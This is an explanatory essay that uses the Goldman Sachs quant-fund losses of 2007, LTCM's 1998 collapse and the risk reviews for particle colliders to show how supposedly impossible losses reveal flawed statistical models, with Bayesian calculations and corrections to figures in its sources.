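# "25-sigma events": what a supposedly impossible loss says about the model that ruled it out

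## Goldman Sachs in August 2007: the remark, the losses and the arithmetic

A "25-sigma event" is an outcome 25 standard deviations from the average. Sigma is the symbol for the standard deviation, which measures how widely a quantity varies. The phrase became well known in August 2007, when several hedge funds that traded shares by computer lost large sums within a few days. On 13 August the Financial Times quoted David Viniar, chief financial officer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, as saying that the bank had been "seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the normal distribution, or bell curve, nobody should expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. Writers on risk have since used the remark as the standard example of blaming bad luck for the failure of a broken model.

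That reading is mostly fair, but it leaves out what moved by 25 standard deviations and whose estimate of the standard deviation was used.

### The funds and the money

Goldman's losses were in its quantitative, or "quant", funds, which choose trades by statistical rules. Most of the funds that lost money that week were also "market-neutral". They bought shares that ranked well under their rules and sold short an equal value of shares that ranked badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The effects of a rise or fall in the whole market then roughly cancel out, and the fund earns the difference in return between the shares it bought and the shares it sold short. That difference is small, so the funds borrowed heavily to increase it.

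In a statement on 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) named three funds in difficulty: Global Equity Opportunities (GEO), the North American Equity Opportunities Fund and Global Alpha, its flagship, which traded several kinds of asset. GEO had about $3.6 billion left. Goldman and a group of outside investors were adding $3 billion, $2 billion of it from the bank itself, according to *Goldman in $3bn bailout of fund* (Mackintosh, 2007). Viniar told analysts, "This is not a rescue," but headlines called it one, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*.

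Accounts of the losses differ, mainly because they concern different funds and different periods. Global Alpha had fallen 27% since January, and Viniar said more than half of that fall came in the last week. Institutional Investor's *Dog Days of Alpha* reported from the same conference call that GEO fell by more than 30% in that week alone. Mackintosh's figure for GEO, a loss of about $1.5 billion, is roughly consistent with this, since a fund that loses $1.5 billion and has $3.6 billion left is down 29%. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) attribute the 27% loss to GEO in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, apparently confusing the two funds.

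The economist Brad DeLong mocked this kind of explanation on 12 August, before Viniar spoke. He imagined a fund manager who blames his losses on a 16-standard-deviation event, and answered that the event cannot have happened because the universe is too young to have produced one. Naked Capitalism's *Brad DeLong is Proven Right* (2007) set the joke beside Viniar's words. The commentator Bill Bonner wrote that either August had brought events that should happen once in 100,000 years or Goldman's models were wrong.

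In *One Question for David Viniar*, Salmon asked what exactly had moved by 25 sigma, since markets had been volatile but not that volatile. A reader of Naked Capitalism supplied figures on market volatility from the Financial Times's Lex column. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 6% in four weeks, and moves of that size in either direction had occurred 123 times since the end of 1986.

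### From a sigma to a probability

A standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance between each observation and the average. In *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, Kane and Enos (2008) calculated it for a market-neutral share portfolio that they ran. Over 676 trading days up to 7 August 2007, the portfolio's average daily return was 0.036% and its standard deviation was 0.228%. A one-day loss of 0.42% was therefore two standard deviations below the average, or a 2-sigma loss.

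So far there is no probability in the picture. To get one, somebody has to assume a shape for the distribution of returns, and the customary choice is the normal distribution, also called Gaussian. About two thirds of its results fall within one sigma of the average, and large deviations become rare extremely fast. The chance of a result at least as extreme as a given value is the tail probability. For losses it is the area under the curve beyond that value on the losing side. When k is large, the chance of a loss of k sigma or worse is close to

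e^(−k²/2) ÷ (k√(2π)).

Because k is squared in the exponent, each further sigma reduces the probability of a loss by a larger factor than the one before. A 3-sigma loss is about 17 times rarer than a 2-sigma loss. By the figures in Cook's *Table of normal tail probabilities*, a 25-sigma loss is about 45 billion times rarer than a 24-sigma loss.

Dowd and colleagues calculated the average wait for progressively larger sigma events. The wait in trading days is one divided by the tail probability, and dividing by 250, the number of trading days in a year, gives the wait in years.

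| Size of daily loss | Average wait, if losses are normal |
|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 trading days |
| 3 sigma | about 3 years |
| 4 sigma | 126 years |
| 5 sigma | about 14,000 years |
| 6 sigma | about 4 million years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years |
| 8 sigma | 6.4 trillion years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The universe is roughly 14 billion years old, far too young for even one 8-sigma loss to be expected under a normal distribution. Excel could not calculate the probabilities beyond 7 sigma, and the mathematical software MATLAB returned zero from 9 sigma upwards, so Dowd and colleagues had to write their own function to reach 25.

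The "once in 100,000 years" that Bonner and others quoted corresponds to an event of about 5.4 sigma. The expected wait for a 25-sigma event is about 10¹³⁰ times longer. Few people have any feeling for these numbers. When one of the paper's authors asked students and colleagues at Nottingham University Business School how likely a 25-sigma event was, nobody had any idea, and most guessed it would happen more often than once in 100,000 years.

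The paper makes a mistake with percentages. Its table correctly gives the daily probability of a 25-sigma loss as 3.057 × 10⁻¹³⁶ per cent, or about 3.06 × 10⁻¹³⁸, which is half of Cook's figure for moves in either direction. The text, however, omits the "per cent" and uses 3.057 × 10⁻¹³⁶ as the probability, which is a hundred times too high. Squaring that number to get the chance of two such days in a row gives a result ten thousand times too high. The mistake does not affect the paper's argument. The waiting time and the comparison with winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row are both correct.

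The squaring matters more than the slip because it treats the two days as independent, which means assuming that a terrible Wednesday made a terrible Thursday no more likely. That assumption is about the causes of the losses rather than the shape of the curve, and it was a bad one to make that week.

### Rebuilding the week

Outsiders could not see the funds' positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, built a stand-in. Each day, from more than 3,600 American shares, their strategy buys those that did worse than the average the day before and shorts those that did better. Each position is proportional to the share's gap from the average, and the total bought equals the total shorted. The strategy makes money when these relative moves reverse. No fund would trade anything so crude, and Khandani and Lo used it only to detect what had happened to funds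 of this general kind.

They used the strategy's daily standard deviation for 2006, which was 0.52%, because a figure for 2007 would have included the event they were trying to measure. Each sigma in the table is a day's return divided by 0.52%.

| August 2007 | Strategy's return | In sigmas | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | 1.0 | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | 2.2 | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | 5.4 | +1.44% |
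| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | 5.5 | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | 11.4 | +0.04% |

The three losing days add up to 6.85%. If days are independent, the standard deviation of a three-day total is √3 times the daily one, or 0.90%, so the loss was 7.6 sigma. Friday's gain was even larger relative to the daily standard deviation. Over the whole week the strategy lost 0.43%, which is not unusual. IHS Markit's *Quantifying the Quant Crisis* (2012) found the same contrast in the returns to share characteristics that quant funds commonly trade on. Returns for August as a whole looked normal, but daily returns from 8 to 10 August included many moves beyond 3 sigma.

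Single losing days in this proxy were thus between about 2 and 5.5 sigma, far below 25. The largest were still far too large for the bell curve, under which a 5.5-sigma loss occurs about once in 200,000 years. Here, two losses of nearly that size fell on consecutive days.

Leverage helps to explain how a Goldman fund could lose 30% in a week, but not how a 5-sigma loss could become a 25-sigma one. With positions worth eight times its capital, a level that Khandani and Lo thought realistic, the strategy would have lost 4.64%, 11.33% and 11.43% on the three days, about a quarter of its capital in total. But borrowing multiplies the standard deviation by the same factor as the losses, so the number of sigmas doesn't change.

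### A crowd at the exit

Khandani and Lo hypothesise that one or more funds or bank trading desks had to liquidate a large market-neutral share portfolio in a hurry on 7 and 8 August, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral. By the end of July, funds and trading desks with several lines of business had lost money on American subprime mortgages and other credit. Shares were easier to sell than credit, so an investor who needed cash quickly would have sold shares.

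To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which raises theirs. Any other fund with similar holdings then loses on both sides, even if the market as a whole hardly moves. Some of those funds reach their own loss limits, or their lenders' limits, and cut their positions too, which moves prices further in the same direction. On this account, this happened on 9 August. When the selling ended, prices quickly moved back.

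Several details fit this explanation. The S&P 500 rose on the first two losing days, so investors were not abandoning shares in general. Shares in mid-sized companies did worst, and such funds should prefer these because the largest companies offer them little profit and the smallest companies' shares are too hard to trade in bulk. The rebound is the best evidence, because prices would have stayed down if the companies' value had really changed.

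If the hypothesis is right, the funds created much of the danger themselves. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. If one large fund had to abandon it quickly, all the others using it would lose money, whatever the strategy's merits. Economists call this kind of risk endogenous because it arises from the behaviour of the people exposed to it. Its size depends on how much money follows the same strategy and how much of that money is borrowed. A fund that estimates its sigma from past prices learns little about either, especially if no similar rush to exit occurred in that period.

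Past prices could even make the risk look smaller than it was. Strategies like this one buy what others are selling heavily, which steadies prices in ordinary times and lowers measured volatility. Managers then take the low volatility as grounds for borrowing more. They also had a motive to borrow, because the trade was becoming less profitable. The stand-in strategy's average daily return, before costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To match the strategy's 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed positions of almost nine times its capital.

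Khandani and Lo call all of this tentative. They tested one simple strategy on American shares, left out trading costs and had no access to the records of hedge funds or their brokers. They could not tell whether the first sale was forced or whether some managers chose to cut their risk and misjudged how many others held the same shares.

Later evidence tends to support their view. A follow-up under the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated share portfolios built on five valuation factors and found signs that investors had begun selling such portfolios in July. Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, followed a different portfolio minute by minute. It fell in 90% of ten-minute intervals on 7 August and rose in 75% of them that Friday. Prices behave like that under steady selling pressure, not in response to a stream of unrelated news. Pedersen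 was affiliated with AQR, whose own funds had suffered that week, and so was close to the events but not a detached witness.

Goldman gave a similar explanation in a report excerpted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). The bank conceded that "too many quant managers were using the same factors" but maintained that nobody could have forecast the scale of the selling. An anonymous hedge fund manager countered in the same article that Warren Buffett and Charles Munger had been warning about borrowed money in crowded trades for quite some time.

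### Whose sigma?

Portfolios that professionals had built with more care fared much worse than the stand-in, at least when measured in sigmas. Kane and Enos lost 4% on 8 August and another 4% on 9 August. Their standard deviation was 0.228%, so each loss was about 17.5 sigma. Pedersen's portfolio had an annual standard deviation of 6% according to a well-known commercial risk model, or 0.74% over four days. It lost about 25% in four days, which is more than 30 sigma for the period, or an average of nearly 17 sigma a day.

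Much of the difference from Khandani and Lo's result probably comes from the denominator, sigma. A careful manager hedges away the risks in the model, which makes sigma small. A loss from a risk outside the model then amounts to a great many sigmas, and better hedging raises that number further.

The figures behind Viniar's 25 are not public, but Hutchings (2007) reported in *Goldman Sachs flagship fund falls 8%* that Global Alpha's volatility had averaged 17% a year since its launch, or about 1.1% a day. A single 25-sigma day would therefore have cost the fund about 27%, as much as it had lost in the year so far, and several in a row would have nearly wiped it out. By that measure, Viniar cannot have meant Global Alpha as a whole.

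Salmon's question still has no answer, but GEO is a possible candidate. If the fund's daily standard deviation was 0.4%, or about 6% a year, as in Pedersen's example, then a 10% loss on each of three days would count as three 25-sigma moves. The "things" may instead have been individual trading signals inside Goldman's models.

The figure of 25 may therefore be calculated correctly, but it is a mistake to read a waiting time off the bell curve. Pedersen warns against this. He takes a loss of 30 sigma as evidence that the risk model did not cover the danger of everybody selling at once, rather than as a thousand-year flood. Khandani and Lo call it "disingenuous" to say that a strategy succeeds except in the face of 25-standard-deviation events. Because such events would be so improbable, they conclude that either returns have far fatter tails than the bell curve or sigma itself jumps from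 time to time. Kane and Enos found that their estimate of sigma could change quickly. When they added six trading days to their sample, the standard deviation rose from 0.228% to 0.339%, and the same two losses fell from 17.5 sigma to less than 12.

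## From a "10-sigma" loss to a wrong model: Long-Term Capital Management and other crashes

Nine years before Viniar's remark, partners at another hedge fund had explained its ruin in much the same way. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund mainly looked for similar assets, often bonds, whose prices had drifted apart, and bet that the gap would close. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily. According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, its positions between 1994 and 1997 were 14 to 31 times its own capital.

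In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. LTCM had little at stake in Russia, but banks and funds with more at stake there sold other assets to cover their losses, and this widened the gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow. LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August, as Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* reports. By mid-September its value had fallen from more than $4.6 billion to $600 million, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together large banks to put in new money.

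The former options trader Nassim Taleb recalls in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that he heard at least two of the partners call this a "10 sigma" event. A textbook supplement from McGraw Hill also describes the collapse as "something like a 10 standard deviation event". That is about right by the fund's own figures. LTCM had told its investors to expect a standard deviation of $45 million a day, so the loss on 21 August was about 12 sigma. It also gave them a monthly figure of $206 million, which is the daily figure times the square root of 21, the usual number of trading days in a month. This calculation again assumes that days are independent.

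### Measuring the ruler

Taleb answers the partners with what he calls "Wittgenstein's ruler". Somebody who measures a table with a ruler may also be using the table to measure the ruler. If a kitchen table measures three kilometres, the sensible conclusion is that the ruler is wrong. In LTCM's case, the ruler is the bell curve together with the fund's estimate of sigma.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Suppose that only two descriptions of the fund's returns are possible, the normal distribution and one rival. After the event, the probability that the normal is correct is

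P(normal | event) = P(normal) × P(event | normal) ÷ [P(normal) × P(event | normal) + P(rival) × P(event | rival)].

P(normal) and P(rival) are the probabilities a person assigned to the two descriptions before the event, and P(event | normal) is the chance of the event if returns are normal. For a move of 10 sigma or more in one direction, that chance is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, or 1 in 1.31 × 10²³. (Taleb's text has "1 in 1.31 × 10⁻²³", a misprint.) His rival description is a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get fatter as a number called its degrees of freedom falls. With 2 degrees of freedom and the same scale, it gives the event a probability of 1 in 203.

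Someone who started out thinking the two models equally likely should now give the normal model a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Someone who started out 99.9999% sure of the normal model should now give it about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. To still think it more likely than not, a person would need to have given the rival model a starting probability of less than about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence about a hedge fund.

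Taleb's alternative to the normal distribution, a Student-t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, has no finite standard deviation, so "10 sigma" has to mean ten times its scale parameter, which isn't quite what the partners meant. A fairer comparison leads to the same conclusion. With 3 degrees of freedom, and a scale that makes the standard deviation equal to the normal's, a 10-sigma loss has a probability of about 1 in 4,800. Someone who was 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution before the loss would still give it a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ afterward.

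Improbable things happen constantly, so a tiny probability counts against a model only if a credible rival makes the event more likely. Any particular hand of 13 cards has a probability of 1 in 635 billion, but a player who picks up an ordinary hand does not conclude that the dealer cheated, because cheating would not make that hand more likely. Thirteen spades would be suspicious because a dishonest dealer is more likely to deal them than an honest one. Similarly, a 10-sigma loss is evidence against the normal distribution because another credible model made the loss far more probable.

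For the same reason, the calculation doesn't show that the Student-t is correct. Taleb considers only two candidates "to simplify". A fuller list would include a clerical error in the price record, which traders call a "bad print", and a normal distribution with a much larger sigma. Either could be more probable than the normal distribution the fund had estimated. Taleb also stresses that a long calm cannot rule out fat tails the way one huge move can rule out thin ones, because a fat-tailed process is calm most of the time too.

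### Which assumption broke?

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, quoted Viniar in a 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. He gave a simpler explanation than bad luck: "the model was wrong". That follows from Bayes' rule, but such a model has at least three assumptions that can fail separately: the shape of the curve, its spread (sigma), and the independence of one day from the next.

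The usual explanation for a supposedly impossible loss is that the model's distribution has the wrong shape. Dowd and colleagues considered the objection that real losses have fat tails and dismissed it in a footnote as "true but irrelevant". They asked what it would matter if the probability of a 25-sigma loss were about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ instead of 3 × 10⁻¹³⁶, and invited anyone who disagreed to do the calculations. Under a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as the normal, the probability is about 1.36 × 10⁻⁵, or one trading day in roughly 295 years. A bank with 300 unrelated portfolios of this kind should expect such a day about once a year. Fat tails can therefore make a large practical difference, so the footnote is wrong as a general claim.

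If the tails of daily returns were only slightly fat, a 25-sigma loss would still be practically impossible. Under a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, the expected wait for one is about 100 million years. With 4 degrees of freedom, which gives fatter tails, the wait falls to about 2,100 years, and estimates for daily share returns are commonly around 3 or 4.

Underestimating the spread can have an even larger effect. If the true sigma is ten times the one in the model, a 25-sigma loss is a 2.5-sigma loss, which the ordinary bell curve produces about every 161 trading days. Haldane's speech has evidence that errors approaching this size were possible. He compared what he called the Golden Decade, from October 1998 to June 2007, with much longer records for Britain. The long-run standard deviation was 4 times greater for economic growth, 5 times for unemployment, 7 times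 for inflation and 12 times for earnings. These figures describe the national economy, not hedge funds, but they show that an estimate of sigma based on a quiet decade can be far too low.

Haldane also measured past returns as if that decade's share returns were the true distribution. By that measure, the three worst months on record, two in the South Sea crash of 1720 and one in October 1987, were events of 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 sigma. LTCM had made a similar mistake. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, concluded that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets.

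Goldman gave another example in January 2015. The Swiss National Bank had held the franc down against the euro since 2011, but on 15 January it stopped without warning, and the franc moved by 30% that day. Harvey Schwartz, who had succeeded Viniar as chief financial officer, called the result "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* (2015) traced his sigma to the years of the peg, when the franc's volatility was about 2%, and pointed out that the currency had moved far more before then. If the 2% is an annual figure, as volatility usually is, then sigma was about 0.13% a day and the move was more than 230 sigma, far above Schwartz's figure. His sigma was based on a period when the central bank was limiting the franc's movements, so it could not show how far the franc might move once the bank stopped.

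Neither fatter tails nor a wider spread explains well why the moves came "several days in a row", as Viniar said. The table takes "several" to mean three and assumes that the days are independent.

| Model of daily losses | Average wait for one 25-sigma day | Average wait for three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 1.4 × 10⁴¹⁰ years |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 295 years | 1.6 trillion years |
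| Normal, true sigma ten times larger | 161 trading days | about 17,000 years |

With the Student-t, the probability of three such days in a row is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Fat tails make one such day plausible, but three in a row remain practically impossible. The larger sigma explains the run better. But if the model's sigma had always been ten times too small, 92% of days would have fallen more than one model sigma from the average, compared with 32% under the normal distribution, and anybody checking the model would have noticed within a few weeks. The model's sigma must therefore have been roughly right until the true sigma jumped. This means the days were not independent, and a bad day was a sign that the next would probably be volatile too.

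Large market losses often build up over several days. In *Critical Market Crashes*, Sornette examined the 14 largest unbroken runs of losses in the Dow Jones index of American shares during the twentieth century. Only three lasted one or two days, and nine lasted four days or more. The worst ended on Black Monday, 19 October 1987. The index fell 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and then 22.6% on successive trading days, or 30.7% in all. Sornette takes such runs as a sign that price changes, usually close to independent from day to day, become correlated for a while.

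The days are often linked because many investors are selling for the same reason. Khandani and Lo explained August 2007 this way, and the explanation also fits LTCM. According to *How to Lose Money in the Financial Markets*, LTCM's losses grew worse because others had copied its trades and were in the same trouble.

Sometimes investors sell at the same time because they rely on similar risk models. Brinley Codd and Gimber, two Bank of England staff, give two examples in *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability*. Before Black Monday, many investors had bought "portfolio insurance", which sold automatically as prices fell and was based on a pricing formula that assumes normal returns. In 2003, a rise in volatility led Japanese banks with similar risk models to sell government bonds at the same time. They think the selling would probably have been less correlated if the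 models had not been so widely used. If so, relying on the assumption of normal returns helped cause losses that the assumption had ruled out.

Dependence between people can also explain the fat tails. The mathematical case for the normal distribution is the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve. In *Tails of the unexpected*, Haldane and Nelson (2012) argue that traders break this condition of independence by watching, copying and lending to one another, which produces fat tails. They estimate that a 3-sigma fall in share prices would happen once in 64 years under a normal distribution but actually happens about once in 8. On this view, the fat tails are partly a result of dependence, so a model that changes the shape of the curve but still treats days as independent leaves out that cause.

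### Can a changing sigma save the bell curve?

An obvious repair is to let sigma vary. In the best-known family of such models, called GARCH, each day's sigma depends on the size of recent moves. Suppose that each day's variance (sigma squared) is nine tenths of the previous day's variance plus one tenth of the previous day's squared return. After a 25-sigma day, sigma rises about eightfold. A loss of the same size the next day is then about a 3.1-sigma event, and a third the day after is about a 2.3-sigma event, so neither is practically impossible under the model. The first loss is still a 25-sigma event, because no large recent moves had raised sigma beforehand.

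Taleb calls such patches inadequate and potentially "downright fraudulent", partly because they fit too easily. He concedes that a normal distribution with a changing variance can reproduce any finite set of fat-tailed data, but warns that a method that can fit every crash afterwards need not have predicted any of them. He also objects that the estimates are unstable. GARCH uses squared returns, and the precision of an estimated average of squares depends on the fourth powers of the returns. In 55 years of S&P 500 data, a single day supplied about 80% of the sum of those fourth powers, whereas the largest day should supply about 0.8% under a normal distribution.

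Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, are more tolerant of statistical methods. They think these methods can handle volatility that varies over time, but that no method can fully capture an abrupt change in institutions or business conditions. That seems the better judgement, because volatility does cluster. After a large move on Wednesday, a model that includes the clustering will forecast higher risk for Thursday, which a fat-tailed model that treats days as independent cannot do. Taleb is still right about the opening shock, and he is right that a good fit to past crashes is weak evidence about the next one.

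A cruder fix is to use a bigger sigma. Stuart Armstrong defends a version of this in *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model* (2014). His example is Black Monday, which he describes as a 20-sigma event with a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰. The normal distribution actually gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, and 10⁻⁵⁰ belongs to a move of about 15 sigma, but his point holds for either number. People who distrust a model often double or triple its probability, which is useless when the probability is that small. He argues that multiplying the standard deviation by seven would have been enough to make the crash a once-in-a-century day.

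Seven is too many. A once-in-a-century trading day is close to 4 sigma under the normal distribution, not 3 as Armstrong says, so five would be enough. With seven, a crash as large as Black Monday should happen about every two years.

Several readers disputed the idea in the comments. One argued that inventing a multiplier cannot rescue a model that fails so spectacularly, and that it would be better to accept that the process behind the prices is unstable. Armstrong replied that he was claiming only that stretching the range works better than inflating the probability. Another reader pointed out that stock returns are not bell-shaped, so a wider bell fits the extremes but misfits everything else. (The wider curve would greatly overestimate moderate moves, not underestimate them as this reader wrote, because with sigma seven times larger 89% of days would lie beyond the old 1-sigma mark.)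 The objection is sound if the purpose is to describe ordinary days, but Armstrong's multiplier is better understood as a rough allowance for ignorance about the worst day.

Judging by the figures in a third comment, people could have rejected the normal distribution well before Black Monday's 20-sigma crash. In about 24,000 days of Dow Jones data, the commenter counted roughly 28 moves of 4.5 sigma or more, where a normal distribution should produce fewer than one. Five "once in 100 years" days occurred between 1915, when the record began, and 1922.

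### How far the verdict reaches

Taleb suggests rejecting the normal distribution after any event beyond 4 or 5 sigma. This is reasonable for a single series chosen in advance, but less safe when people search many series and report the most surprising day. Suppose 10,000 independent series are all perfectly normal. In a year of 250 trading days they produce 2.5 million observations, and chance alone should yield about 79 upward moves of 4 sigma or more and about 0.7 of 5 sigma or more. An analyst who found one 5-sigma day among them and concluded that the model was broken would be wrong.

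Prior confidence also matters more at 5 sigma. Under Taleb's alternative to the normal distribution, with 2 degrees of freedom, a 5-sigma move has a probability of about 1 in 53. After seeing one, somebody who began 99.9% sure that the normal distribution was right should drop to about 1.5%, but somebody who began 99.9999% sure should still be about 94% sure. Few people could justify starting at 99.9999% for a financial market, though it might be fair for a well-understood measuring instrument. Neither caveat makes any difference at 10 sigma or 25.

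A model that fails in the tail can still be useful elsewhere. Lo and Mueller compare financial models to Newton's mechanics, which physicists still use within its limits although it fails at very high speeds. One of Armstrong's readers estimated that a log-normal curve, the version of the bell curve that analysts usually apply to share prices, fits about 99% of daily changes. The value of most short-dated options depends mainly on moves within 2 sigma, so the curve prices them tolerably well.

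People at LTCM knew this distinction. In the 1980s Eric Rosenfeld, later an LTCM partner, priced bond options at the bank Salomon Brothers with a log-normal distribution, or sometimes a normal one for simplicity. He told MacKenzie that the choice had not mattered, because "we weren't out in a region where the particular specification of the model mattered". MacKenzie warns against exaggerating how much the group depended on its models. John Meriwether, who led the group at Salomon and then at LTCM, found mathematics helpful but thought it more important to know who held which bonds and why.

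## The Large Hadron Collider: doubting a tiny probability before anything happens

Taleb's calculation can discredit a model only after an "impossible" loss has happened. Some disasters would leave nobody alive to do the calculation, so any doubt about the model has to come beforehand. In 2008 physicists were about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring near Geneva, 27 kilometres in circumference, in which protons collide at very high energies. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, had concluded that it would not. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how much to trust such a conclusion.

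### One formula, before and after

Suppose that experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if their argument is sound, meaning that its theory, its model and its calculations are all good enough for the purpose. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound. The experts have estimated P(X|A), the probability of X given A. Anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs P(X), which is

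P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is then just under one in a billion, while the chance that it is flawed and a catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts' argument is flawed.

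If the catastrophe did occur, Bayes' rule and the same numbers would put the probability that the argument had been sound at P(X|A) × P(A) ÷ P(X), or about 1 in 1,000. Someone who had been 99.9% sure of the argument should now be 99.9% sure that it was flawed. This is Taleb's reasoning about LTCM, and it applies equally to Viniar's 25-sigma days. P(X) is the overall probability of catastrophe before the event, and it includes the chance that the argument is flawed. So anyone who would blame the model rather than bad luck after a disaster should already count the chance of a bad model as part of the risk.

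A possible flaw in the argument matters much less when the estimate is high, and an estimate of 10% would hardly change. A flaw also doesn't create a danger by itself. If the catastrophe would have only a one-in-a-billion chance even if the argument failed, P(X) stays at about one in a billion however shaky the argument is. The result depends as much on P(X|not A) as on P(not A), and P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate.

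### How often arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory (T), model (M) and calculation (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the laws of gravity. The model applies it to a particular case, such as one asteroid's path past the Earth. The formula treats whether the arithmetic is correct as independent of the theory and the model, since people can calculate correctly from a bad model.

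Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is their example of a failed theory. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A physicist who left it out today would be using a bad model rather than a failed theory, because the theory now includes it.

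Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 6, within a range of 4 to 8. They understood the nuclear physics, but they wrongly assumed in their model that one ingredient, lithium-7, would be practically inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Armstrong sets the test beside Black Monday to show that margins of error can be badly wrong in a hard science too.

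Calculations can fail because of simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. For a rough error rate, Ord and colleagues look to hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong despite strong reasons to get them right. They think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is reasonable for risk analysts. They also cite a study's estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

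These rates are only loosely relevant. A retracted biomedical paper is not much like a safety review by physicists, and many errors are harmless, like the hundredfold slip with percentages in the paper by Dowd and colleagues. Serious flaws, meanwhile, can go unnoticed forever. The evidence is good enough to show that claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of error would be absurd, but too rough to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

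### Thirty steps from cosmic rays to safety

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an earlier machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, collides gold nuclei. People feared these collisions might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet.

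The usual argument that colliders are safe is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) noticed a gap in this argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet it makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light and would probably break up in the next collision. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

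They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Since astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives an annual risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹.

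Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which they say would "easily overshadow the risk estimate". But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.3% is the chance of a flaw, not of a catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds more to the risk than the calculated bound only if the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails is above about 1 in 1.5 million. That may well be so, but it has to be argued separately.

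Physicists also made mistakes in interpreting their results. Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that their bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. (At the bound itself, the probability is 63%.) Over RHIC's planned ten years the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which for six billion people means up to 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's safety review at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and its authors withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. Kent stresses that these are upper limits and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. His paper misstated one of the review's bounds by a factor of two, which he corrected in 2015.

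In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published when RHIC had been running for about five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised a subtler problem. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. This matters less for strangelets, because the other planets have survived too, and their destruction need not have harmed anybody here. It matters most for "vacuum decay", a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere.

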